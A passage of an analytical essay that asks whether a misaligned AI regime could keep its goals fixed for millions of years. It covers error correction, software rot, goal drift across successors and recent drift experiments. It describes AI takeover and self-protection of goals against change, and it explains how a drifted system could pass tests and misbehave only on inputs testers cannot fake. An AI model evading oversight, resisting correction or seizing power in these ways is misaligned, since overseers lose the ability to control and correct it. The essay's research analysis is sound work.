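A shared software flaw is more worrying because every copy contains it. For example, a clock that counts nanoseconds in 64 bits runs out of numbers after about 585 years. If every copy uses the same kind of clock and started counting at the same time, all the clocks run out together. Every machine could then give the same wrong answer, and a majority vote among them would not correct it. The repair program is the worst place for such a flaw because it can overwrite every copy.

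Another candidate is a self-spreading program, like today's computer worms. The copies have to communicate to compare and repair their data, and a worm could travel over the same connections. Isolating the copies would help, and it has little downside for stored records. If the nine copies in the example compared their data once a decade instead of once a year, the expected number of errors in a billion years would rise to about 0.013. Two more copies would bring it back below one millionth. But the systems that govern can't isolate themselves for a decade, because they have to coordinate with each other.

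People might also plant a correlated failure deliberately. Formation Research suggests designing AI systems to degrade or stop working after a certain time, so that any lock-in they created would end. It also proposes a built-in restart, but concedes that an AI able to modify its own architecture could defeat it. Such an AI could probably defeat an expiry date too, and it would have good reason to look for one and a long time to find it.

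The usual defense against shared faults is diversity. A regime could run several kinds of hardware, write its critical programs more than once and install each update on a few machines first. This costs more, and the versions will sometimes differ in what they treat as correct behavior. It also makes faults less correlated but not independent. If copies of one AI write all the versions, they may make the same mistake in each.

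Nobody knows how low the remaining risk could go, and testing wouldn't reveal it. Rosenthal (2010) questions the common belief that data is safe with a few backups and occasional checks of checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. For a regime to have even odds of preserving 10^13 bits for a billion years, each protected bit would need a half-life of 10^22 years. A very rich regime could test this by watching 10^22 protected bits for a year. But the test would measure independent errors, which redundancy already handles, and would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in a billion years and strikes everything at the same time.

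A correlated failure might not end the lock-in either. If a few disconnected archives survived, along with machines able to read them, the theorem-provers could restart with their original goal. The outcome would then depend on who controlled the factories and weapons by then.

### Would self-replicating machines die out?

Over long periods, machines also have to build their own replacements, and each generation might be slightly worse than the last. Kowald's *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) uses this idea to explain why we have never found an alien probe in our solar system. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, mines raw materials there and builds copies of itself, which fly on to more stars.

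Kowald uses the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, as a model for the problem. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so they also make the protein parts of new ribosomes. If their accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation makes more mistakes than the one before, until protein production collapses. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a stable level.

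In Kowald's toy model, each generation of probes works 95% as well as the previous one, so the *n*th generation works at 0.95^*n* of the original level. Building a copy takes 500 years at first, takes longer as quality falls, and becomes impossible once quality drops to 10%, which happens after 45 generations. If the stars are 5 light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years from home. They take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

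Digital error correction doesn't answer this directly. Kowald's errors come from cutting, welding and assembling parts, and they build up even if no bit changes in the probe's computer. But an intact blueprint gives each generation a fixed standard to measure its parts against, and the toy model leaves this out. Suppose inspection closes half the gap between each new probe and a perfect one. The quality *S* then follows

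*S*(*n* + 1) = 0.95 *S*(*n*) + 0.5 (1 − 0.95 *S*(*n*)),

which settles at about 95% and stays there indefinitely. In reality the inspection tools would wear out too, so the probes would have to remove faults at least as fast as they introduced them. This is a threshold like the one for ribosomes.

Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe above the threshold, but argues that nobody would want to. Greater accuracy requires more checks and heavier equipment, which slows replication, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would gain little from a probe that still works after 40,000. This argument may hold for mortal aliens, but it fails for the theorem-provers. They don't age, and most of the theorems they could prove lie in the distant future, so they would accept slower replication in exchange for reliability.

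A self-replicating probe might also be unable to make all of its own parts. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) suggests that the obstacles are aging materials and incomplete manufacturing chains. It is unclear, for instance, how a probe could make electrical insulation or package computer chips from inorganic materials alone, or which materials would survive a journey of more than 10,000 years. These are reasons to doubt small probes that start from bare rock, but they matter less to a regime on Earth that has inherited a whole industrial economy.

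### Why complex systems rot

Robin Hanson's objection would apply even if no stored bit ever changed and every machine part were perfect. In *Rot*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he notes that a program can survive for a century without losing a bit and still rot, meaning that it becomes harder and harder to change in useful ways.

Hanson, who spent nine years as a software engineer, traces this to the loss of modularity. Engineers first divide a program into parts that depend on each other as little as possible, so that they can change one without changing the others. When the hardware changes or customers ask for new features, engineers usually have to make matching changes in several parts, and those parts must keep matching from then on. Each adaptation adds more of these links, so every later change takes more work.

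Hanson gives no formula for this, but a simple calculation shows how quickly the number of changes can grow. If each change forces *m* further changes on average, and each of those forces *m* more, a single adaptation requires an average of 1/(1 − *m*) changes in total. That is 2 changes when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *m* reaches 1, the average total is infinite.

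Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* extends the argument to institutions. Legal systems grow more complex and resistant to change. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones. Industries innovate much less when a few firms dominate them. Intrusive, globally coordinated regulation can have the same effect, and Hanson believes it did in nuclear power. Competition limits the damage because new firms replace declining ones, so the economy as a whole keeps improving. A world government has no such replacements. Hanson therefore asks whether it would resemble an open industry or a single aging firm, and leaves the question open.

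A misaligned AI that ruled the world alone would have even fewer rivals than the governments Hanson has in mind. It might also fail to notice its own decline. On the podcast, Hanson observes that armies often fight badly after a long peace because nothing has tested them.

If decay did make a regime more fragile, it could greatly shorten the regime's lifespan. A regime with a constant one-in-a-million risk of falling each year has even odds of lasting about 690,000 years. If the risk starts at one in a million but rises by one in a billion every year, the regime has even odds of lasting only about 36,000 years.

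Hanson's own evidence gives some reason to doubt that rot works this way. *Will World Government Rot?* reports that firms grow more slowly as they age, but that their death rate doesn't seem to depend on age. A lack of rivals removes the pressure that keeps a system in good condition, but it also removes the competitors that would bring down a weak one. Hanson suggests that government agencies may survive for a very long time while becoming less useful. A decayed AI regime could likewise stay in power for a very long time if its only potential challengers were powerless humans. It would fall if it decayed so far that it could no longer maintain its machines, or if a challenger became strong enough to exploit its weakness.

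### What it would cost to prevent rot

Defenders of lock-in can reply that a digital regime could restore its systems from a clean copy. Finnveden and colleagues propose frequent resets to protect against changing goals, and a reset would also remove the tangle of links that Hanson describes. But it would remove useful adaptations too, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that constantly resetting every system is incompatible with acting competently. Mines, factories and power lines can't be restored from a copy, so the restored software would have to work with equipment that had changed in the meantime.

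The regime could instead rebuild its systems from scratch, as human organizations regularly do. Hanson says that Google rewrites essentially all of its software every three years, and *Will World Government Rot?* describes how the emperor Justinian had Roman law restructured and simplified. Google's practice partly undercuts the objection, since an organization can last by replacing its parts before they rot. Rewriting should also be much easier for AI systems that can write software quickly.

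The larger risk is that each rewrite has to carry the goal over into a new system, and a mistake there could be permanent. A regime that rewrote its core systems every three years would do so about 333,000 times in a million years. To have even odds of never corrupting the goal over that period, it would need a failure rate below about one in 480,000 per rewrite. If it could wait 1,000 years between rewrites, a rate of one in 1,400 would be enough, but its systems would decay for longer between rewrites.

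The third option is to stop adapting. Callard raises it on the podcast, and Hanson agrees that a stable environment can prevent rot. His example is software for handling matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Mathematicians don't change the definition of a matrix, so a program written decades ago still works. A firm that refused to change would lose to its competitors, but a ruler without competitors could refuse for much longer.

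Halting technological progress has risks too. Finnveden and colleagues note that a regime that did so too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. It would also be badly placed to deal with a problem that its existing technology couldn't solve. Even a stagnant regime would have to adapt its mines and factories, because rich ore deposits run out and coastlines move.

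A regime could try to combine these options by freezing a small core, such as the stored goal and the programs that repair it, and letting everything else change. *Will World Government Rot?* raises a similar possibility, that simple, modular systems with few dependencies might be enough to prevent rot. For the theorem-provers, the core could be a proof checker, which is about as stable as the matrix software. But a proof checker can't run an economy or an army. The systems that do would have to keep learning, and the frozen core would have to check whether they still served its goal.

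## Would the goals change as AI systems learn and build successors?

An AI that runs an economy has to keep learning, and learning changes the AI. Error correction can't guarantee that its goals stay the same, because the AI can process a new fact without any mistake and still end up with a different goal. Similarly, a person can become a vegetarian after reading a persuasive book without any fault in their memory.

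### How learning could change a goal

The risk that learning will change an AI's goal depends on how the AI represents that goal. If the goal is stored in a separate file, the AI can learn about mining or chemistry without changing it, and well-kept copies of the file would do much to make a lock-in permanent. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks it may be possible to build competitive AI systems whose values are small, modular and insulated from the rest of the system. Such values would drift much less from internal causes than human values do.

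Neither people nor current neural networks seem to work this way. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) describes a neural network's goals as scattered across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The same parameters store the network's knowledge, so training it on chemistry can also change its goals. To keep the goals fixed while the knowledge changes, someone would first have to find out which parameters do what.

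The theorem-provers' drive to prove theorems might consist of thousands of learned preferences, some for proofs that pass the checker and others for results that nobody has stored yet. Suppose the copies discover a branch of mathematics in which they can generate trivial variations by the billion. Each success strengthens the habits that produced it, and the preference for new results gradually weakens. After a few centuries, the copies are filling planets with near-duplicates, even though no computer ever made an error.

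Finnveden and colleagues list four things that change human goals: hunger and other physical conditions, aging, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They suspect that humans respond to these things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce, so developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove such responses. A misaligned AI's developers lacked that understanding, so the AI might have picked up any of the four responses in some form. Even a well-designed AI would have to take in new information. Finnveden and colleagues think the resulting drift might be exceptionally rare but can't be confident. Researchers have only begun to measure goal drift in existing models.

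Tomasik adds that AI could make drift faster, because programmers can change software far more quickly than evolution changes brains. The regime may also have no single goal to protect. If it is a society of many systems that each pursue their own objectives, its overall direction depends on how they interact, and shifts whenever the mix of systems changes.

### Why an AI would protect its goals

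The main reason to expect stable goals is that an AI would have a motive to keep them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score possible outcomes, unless their designers explicitly counteracted this tendency. In an example that Tomasik quotes, an arsonist could change an agent that loves books into one that enjoys burning them. The agent foresees that its future self would destroy books, which is bad by its current values, so it will go to great lengths to prevent the change.

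This argument explains why an AI would want to preserve its goals, but not how it could. People who take marriage vows or write company bylaws have similar motives, but their values often change anyway. The book lover also knows exactly what the arsonist intends, while an AI that reads a million research papers doesn't know which ones will change its goals.

Some philosophers doubt that an AI would even have a motive to preserve its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to do anything its goals require. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. By then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't failing to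 do anything she wants to do.

A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day. She still wants the wall blue when she decides not to press the button, and she knows this decision will leave it unpainted. The reply is convincing if having a goal means caring whether it is achieved later. It fails if an agent only cares about satisfying whatever goal it has at each moment. One of the paper's authors stressed in the same discussion that the argument doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, which they might keep for other reasons.

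### What the formal results assume

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this difference in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next. The utility function *u* gives each moment a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later scores count for less.

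A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function that it will have at that moment. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on stand for the history up to each moment, it maximizes the expected value of

*u*₁(*h*₁) + *γu*₂(*h*₂) + *γ*²*u*₃(*h*₃) + …

The best plan for this agent is to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface, types a command that sets its utility to 1, and loses interest in winning. A "realistic" agent scores the whole future with its present utility function:

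*u*₁(*h*₁) + *γu*₁(*h*₂) + *γ*²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …

A realistic agent also takes into account that the policy it installs now will determine its future actions. It doesn't use the bug to make itself always satisfied, because that version of itself would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues proved that whenever a realistic agent switches policies, the new policy will choose actions that are as good, by the agent's original utility function, as those of the policy it started with. An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covered only agents that modify themselves when they strictly gain from it.

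Everitt and colleagues also describe an "ignorant" agent, which uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It is indifferent to changing itself, so it may do so by accident. To preserve its goal, an agent must therefore foresee how a change would affect its behavior and judge the result by its current goal.

The proof for realistic agents assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows which of its actions will modify it and how. An AI whose goals shift as a side effect of learning chemistry meets neither condition. The proof also doesn't cover changes that others make to the agent or tampering with its inputs. If the theorem-provers' goal referred to what the proof checker reports, they could alter the checker to accept anything without changing their goal.

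A hedonistic theorem-prover would choose to end the lock-in of its original goal, but humans might not benefit. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case the agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and would be hard to stop. In a milder case, it wouldn't mind being shut down.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect choice. Their agent may fall short of the best achievable total by a small amount *ε*. They proved that after *t* steps of self-modification, the expected loss of future value can be as large as

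*ε* / *γ*^(*t* − 1),

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − *γ*), which is everything the agent could have achieved from then on.

The loss can grow over time because the agent discounts distant losses heavily at the start. If *γ* is 0.99, the best possible total is 100. Suppose the agent tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, one ten-thousandth of that total. A modification that loses 1.5 points after 500 steps reduces the total by only about 0.01 when valued at the start, so the agent may accept it. After about 920 steps, the tolerable loss reaches 100, the entire total.

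Other imperfections don't grow this way. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor loses some value, but the limit on the loss stays the same however long it runs. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each moment, it never loses more than 2 of the 100 points. An AI with the wrong goal would go on pursuing that same goal, so misalignment with humans does not in itself cause drift.

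The exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it, whereas a regime could have its systems check each other. The loss also grows exponentially only because the agent discounts the future. An AI that valued a theorem proved in a million years as highly as one proved today would have no reason to accept distant losses. Tětek and colleagues leave the study of agents that don't discount for future research.

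### A misaligned AI's own alignment problem

A misaligned AI that trains a more capable successor faces the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. Salib argues that the successor would threaten the original AI for the same reasons the original threatened humans.

An AI could train its successor with exactly the same rewards that shaped its own goals, but those rewards may not be what the AI itself cares about. An AI can learn to value something that only coincided with reward during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect all of them. When the experimenters gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

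Salib's main example is an AI that people reward for making paper clips and that comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting clips in molds is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, so it is better by the original measure, but it is a disaster for the first AI because it puts the metal to the wrong use. To avoid this outcome, the first AI would have to find its own goal among its billions of parameters and build that goal into the successor, a problem human researchers haven't solved either.

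The same could happen to the theorem-provers. Proving theorems seems much easier to specify than human values, but this helps only if proving theorems is their goal. If they instead care about some unnamed mixture of habits that led to accepted proofs, they can't write that goal down for a successor.

Making exact copies would avoid the problem for a while, but Salib argues that large groups often behave in ways none of their members want, as corporations and governments do. Salib also thinks the copies are likely to be rivals, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. Running the same AI on faster hardware is less risky, but Salib thinks a large increase in speed could still change its priorities, since it would face different opportunities and tradeoffs.

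### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

The AI could also wait to build a successor until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks that most AI systems would, because of the order in which three abilities are likely to appear: recognizing that a smarter AI could be dangerous, building a smarter AI, and aligning it. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems acquire the abilities in the same order, there will be a period when they can improve themselves but understand that doing so is too dangerous. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide.

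AI systems that don't want to improve themselves may be made to do so anyway. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of takeover and self-improvement expects developers to have their AI systems do this work as soon as they can, and says this has in some ways already started. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also disagrees with Salib about motives. It predicts that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

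Whether an AI should build a successor that might not share its goal depends on what would happen if it waited. Suppose the theorem-provers have only a 10% chance of defeating their rivals without a successor, while a smarter successor would certainly win but has a 50% chance of sharing their goal. If they care only about the goal, they should build the successor. Once they rule the world and have no serious rivals, they lose much less by waiting. Salib's argument is therefore most plausible after a takeover, and the riskiest changes to an AI's goals would probably come during the struggle for power.

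Salib offers the argument as a reason to worry less about AI, but it also makes a lasting lock-in more plausible, because an AI that refuses to build successors avoids the main danger to its goals. It may not need successors to win power either. The same LessWrong commenter expects that an AI could take over the world before it could build a more powerful AI that perfectly shared its values.

### How small errors add up

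If the theorem-provers do build successors, the goal has to survive every handover. Suppose each successor has a 99.9% chance of sharing its predecessor's goal. The chance that the original goal survives *n* handovers is 0.999^*n*, which is about 90% after 100, 37% after 1,000 and 0.005% after 10,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, used this reasoning to argue that an AI must prove its modifications correct. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Yudkowsky says that an AI that doesn't is "guaranteed to go wrong in a billion sequential self-modifications", because each one brings a separate chance of failure. If each modification had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all billion would succeed has more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point. Ordinary testing couldn't show that the failure rate was low enough to make a billion successes likely.

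The conclusion depends heavily on the number of steps. A billion is plausible if every software update counts, but most updates don't touch the goal. If the theorem-provers needed only 20 new generations to reach technological maturity and then stopped, the same 99.9% reliability would give them a 98% chance of keeping their goal. The failure rate might also fall as later generations became better at alignment, and if it fell fast enough, they would have a good chance of never failing. Better alignment wouldn't undo earlier mistakes, though, because a generation that inherited the wrong goal would use its greater skill to preserve that goal.

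The calculation also treats a goal as either intact or lost, when it could change by degrees. If each successor's goal differs slightly from its predecessor's in a random direction, many of the changes cancel out. After 1,000 handovers, the goal would typically be only about 32 times as far from the original as after one, because random changes add up with the square root of their number. If something pushed every change in the same direction, the goal would be 1,000 times as far away. Selection for growth would have this effect, and so would a flaw shared by every generation's training.

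A regime could prevent even this accumulation by comparing each successor with the original AI, not just with its immediate predecessor. This would work only if the original could tell whether a much more intelligent system shares its goal.

### Why it is hard to trust a smarter successor

Yudkowsky's remedy is to prove each step rather than test it. A proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, while a test covers only the situations tried, so even a billion proved steps need not make failure nearly certain. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that works this way. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

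To use this method, the theorem-provers would need an exact statement of their goal, a mathematical model of the world in which the successor will act, and a description of the successor precise enough to reason about. They are good at finding and checking proofs, but their goal of filling the planets with hardware that proves theorems involves mines and power stations, which nobody can describe completely in mathematics. If their model of the world is wrong, they could approve a bad successor even though the proof has no errors. Yudkowsky claims only that an AI that proves its changes correct has some chance of working if it gets everything else right.

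Tomasik considers such proofs extremely difficult, especially for AI systems whose learned networks nobody can interpret. He suspects a basic trade-off in which the systems that can learn without limit are the hardest to prove anything about.

The theorem-provers would also have to decide whether to trust a successor that is more intelligent than they are and whose actions they can't predict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, calls this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If the theorem-provers could work out everything their successor would do, they would hardly need it. A weak chess player can be sure that a chess program will win without foreseeing its moves, but that confidence depends on knowing that the program is trying to win. The theorem-provers don't know their successor's goal, so they can't be confident in the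 same way.

AI systems might try to preserve their goal by building a successor that acts only when it has proved that an action serves that goal. To trust the successor's proofs without checking each one, they would have to believe that whatever its proof system proves is true. If the successor uses the same proof system as they do, Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, creates an obstacle. It implies that a consistent system able to express ordinary arithmetic can't prove, as a general rule, that everything it proves is true. The AI systems could justify trusting a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. They could also accept a very high probability instead of certainty, but then every step would carry a small chance of failure.

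### Resets, votes and unchanged judges

Finnveden and colleagues rely on resets, votes and supervision instead of proof. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, even if its individual AI systems sometimes drifted.

A reset removes everything a system has learned since its last trusted state, including any change in its goals. Resets work well for routine jobs that need little memory. But a system that needs to know modern chemistry will have to relearn it after every reset, and if learning chemistry shifts its goal, the shift will return each time. A reset also can't repair a flaw that was present from the start, such as a goal too vague to settle new cases.

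A majority vote among copies of an AI protects against random drift. If nine copies each have an independent 10% chance of drifting before they judge a case, the chance that at least five have drifted is about 0.09%. But if there is a 10% chance that the case involves an argument that wrongly persuades every copy, the vote is wrong at least 10% of the time, however many copies take part. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest giving the copies different summaries of the case, with the evidence in different orders. If the verdict depends on the order, the institution knows something is wrong, but if every order leads to the same new goal, the copies agree and the vote doesn't detect the change.

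Finnveden and colleagues mention one form of shared drift that could be very large. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would discover, institutions with very different goals might converge on similar behavior once they took philosophy seriously. A vote among philosophically minded copies would then confirm the change. An institution that wanted to keep its original goal would have to ban such inquiry.

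An unchanged copy is more likely to notice shared drift, because it hasn't seen the argument that changed the others. In one version of the proposal, the regime gives it a short, accurate summary of what an experienced copy now wants and asks whether this breaks a rule it never wanted broken. This would catch a large change, such as a theorem-prover deciding to write poetry. It would probably miss a subtle change in what counts as an interesting theorem. An unchanged copy that doesn't know the new mathematics can't tell whether the experienced copy has drifted or just understands the subject better. If it studies the new mathematics to find out, it may drift in the same way.

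The regime could also test its systems in simulated situations. A system whose goals have drifted could hide this by behaving well in every test and badly only in situations that the testers can't fake. It might wait, for example, until it sees the factors of a number so large that nobody in the regime can factor it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and developing tools that read a system's intentions from its internal computations. With good enough tools, a supervisor could detect a change of goals without hearing the argument that caused it. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could eventually build highly transparent AI, but they remain significantly uncertain about how transparent future systems will be.

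All of these methods work best when the judge is about as capable as the system it judges. This condition is met if the regime stops improving its AI. If it wants smarter systems, Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each one only slightly more capable than its testers, and having several testers with more computing power check each decision. Smaller steps make each handover safer but require more handovers. If the regime splits one large improvement into ten small ones, each handover has to be less than a tenth as likely to fail for the goal to be safer overall.

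## What do experiments on current AI systems show about goal drift?

Since 2025, researchers have tested in several ways whether AI systems keep their goals over a few hours or through a training run. These experiments show how well present methods fix a goal and how easily some traits pass from one model to another. They are too short to observe whether a goal lasts a million years. They also can't show how well a far more capable system would preserve its goal if it tried to, because few of the models tested had any reason to guard theirs.

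### Agents under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent received a goal in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first), such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent then received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about more profitable rivals, though no message directly told it to change its goal. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with the goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

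When the goal was profit and the pressure favored lower emissions, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was lower emissions and the pressure favored profit, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent that the assigned goal was its only goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The agents were generally worse at selling the polluting stocks they already held than at choosing clean new ones.

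The agents seem to have drifted because they copied the pattern of their own past behavior, not because the text was long. When Arike and colleagues filled the temporary phase with a single repeated token, the agents drifted little. When the researchers replaced the agent's own messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of such messages, so the agents apparently copied the pattern even when it was nonsense. This explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

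In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the original pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then gave each model a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 rounds, and had the new model manage the fund for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually made it worse. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before they answer often identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the hardest version of the experiment. Each setting had only ten runs. A second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, showed that the effect of inherited transcripts depended heavily on the environment.

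This result matters for one of the safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues propose, in which a fresh copy of an AI judges an experienced one. If the fresh copy reads the experienced copy's full record, it may acquire the same drift it is supposed to detect. Giving it a short summary instead, as they suggest, seems wiser, although a summary can leave out the evidence of drift.

Copying past behavior can also preserve a goal. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions halfway through. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximizing profit. That is a failure for the user, but an AI regime that followed precedent in this way would resist attempts to change its goal. Once an error entered the record, it would be just as hard to correct.

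All of these goals came from a prompt, and Arike and colleagues caution that they didn't study goals acquired in training. Because the theorem-provers got their goal from training, these experiments are better evidence about how an AI would follow its orders than about how long it would keep goals it learned in training.

### Agents that change themselves

An agent that rewrites its own parameters, memory or procedures is closer to the kind of system a long-lived regime would need. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied several such agents and called self-improvement with harmful side effects "misevolution". They mostly measured safety, such as how often an agent refuses harmful requests. Refusal is a trained habit rather than a goal, but it is a useful stand-in for one because developers trained it deliberately and the agent's later learning was about something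 else.

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software problems and store the strategies it learned. Its parameters never changed, but its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when it had access to those strategies. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the rate only to 66.9%.

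Memory can also change behavior suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This was a single simulation, tested on ten questions at a time, but it shows that drift doesn't have to be gradual. A regime that checked its systems at fixed intervals could miss the experience that caused the change.

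Deleting the memories would reverse this kind of drift, but the agent would also lose everything useful it had learned. Changes to the parameters are harder to undo. Shao and colleagues found that models that trained on tasks they had set themselves became steadily less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. We would expect this if Salib is right that the same parameters store both skills and goals. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it began training on its own tasks.

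A group of agents can drift even if none of its members change. Shao and colleagues let a program search for the best way to organize several calls to the same model on coding tasks. The winning procedure produced three answers and had the model combine or choose among them. Under this innocuous-looking procedure, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the last step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer was often the most harmful. The theorem-provers might likewise change what their regime does if they reorganized their departments for efficiency, even if every copy kept its original goal.

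The makers of the agents in these experiments had told them to get better at a task. The agents weren't trying to preserve anything, and nobody checked for other effects along the way. A regime that tested every change against its original goal would probably preserve that goal better, though the partial repairs suggest that a problem can be hard to fix even after someone notices it.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) gave a small model with two billion parameters more direct control over what it became. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, and training strengthened whatever it had rated highly. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting point, with the same questions in the same order, but the resulting models differed widely. Some claimed human-like feelings, one became a loyal supporter of the Party, and another announced that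 its own answer deserved full marks. The last resembles the "hedonistic" agent of Everitt and colleagues, which replaces its goal with one that is always satisfied.

Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and a model this small has no clear goal to defend. Still, the spread of outcomes suggests that if a regime had many identical copies of an AI and each retrained itself by its own judgment, the copies could soon differ from each other as well as from the original.

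### From teacher to student

Models can also pass traits on to other models, sometimes without anyone intending it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigates it further. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names cats, although this training included neither the instruction nor any text about animals.

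If hidden signals reliably carried traits from teacher to student, an AI might pass on its goal without writing it down, along with flaws that no inspection of the training data would reveal. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on the training method. They usually used LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a small add-on to it. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons, though the best size varied with the animal the teacher favored, and it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters. Some traits, such as a love of dolphins, didn't transfer at all, and none of the traits they tried transferred on Llama 3.1.

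The student's new preference also depends heavily on the system prompt, which makes it far from a stable goal. Before training, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of a Qwen model's answers about animals. The model was then trained, with an add-on of suitable size, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Afterward, the figure was 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training and 12.9% when it used none. When the training prompt told the model that it was ChatGPT, the figure was 97.9% under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one.

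The title's claim may be too broad. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through an OpenAI service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's methods, so nobody outside the company can say whether the explanation from open models applies there. Either way, the theorem-provers couldn't count on this effect to pass on their goal, or be sure that filtering a successor's training data would keep unwanted traits out.

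AI systems have also begun to train other models on purpose. Anthropic had AI agents devise training to correct ten kinds of alignment failure and described the results as early positive signals. It didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That test matters most for a line of successors, since each generation would have to keep its goal while learning new tasks.

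### What training favors

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making highly rewarded answers more likely. It can also spread traits that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that such a trait follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let *ω* be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that answer. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

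Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*].

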